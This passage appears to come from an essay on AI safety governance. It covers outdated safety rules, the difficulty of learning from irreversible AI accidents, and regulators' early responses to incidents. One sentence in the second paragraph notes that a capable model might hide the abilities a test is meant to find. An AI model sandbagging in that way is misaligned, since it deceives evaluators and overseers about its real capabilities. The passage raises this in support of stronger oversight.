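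Rapid product change makes safety practices harder to maintain. In several of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review, practitioners struggled to keep documentation up to date as models changed. Rules for AI also become outdated quickly. A standard for aircraft software can remain useful for decades, while a list of required AI tests might be too easy for the next generation of models. This is a reason to set rules about who must check a model and who can stop a release, since those can stay the same when the tests change. Such rules are part of governance, the area where Stelling and colleagues found that companies could improve most by copying each other.

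The most important difference between AI and older industries may be that the worst AI accidents would leave little chance to learn from them. Older industries tightened their rules after people died. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI could cause global or irreversible harm, and that a capable model might hide the abilities a test is meant to find. AI companies and governments therefore can't wait for a disaster to show that a safety practice was worth adopting.

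Stricter rules could come before a major disaster, however, if governments respond to lesser incidents and to test results. A proposal for compulsory auditors came within months of the hack involving OpenAI's models, and the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 after an earlier Anthropic model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. This early response depends on companies continuing to look for worrying results and report them, even though such a result may now prevent a release.
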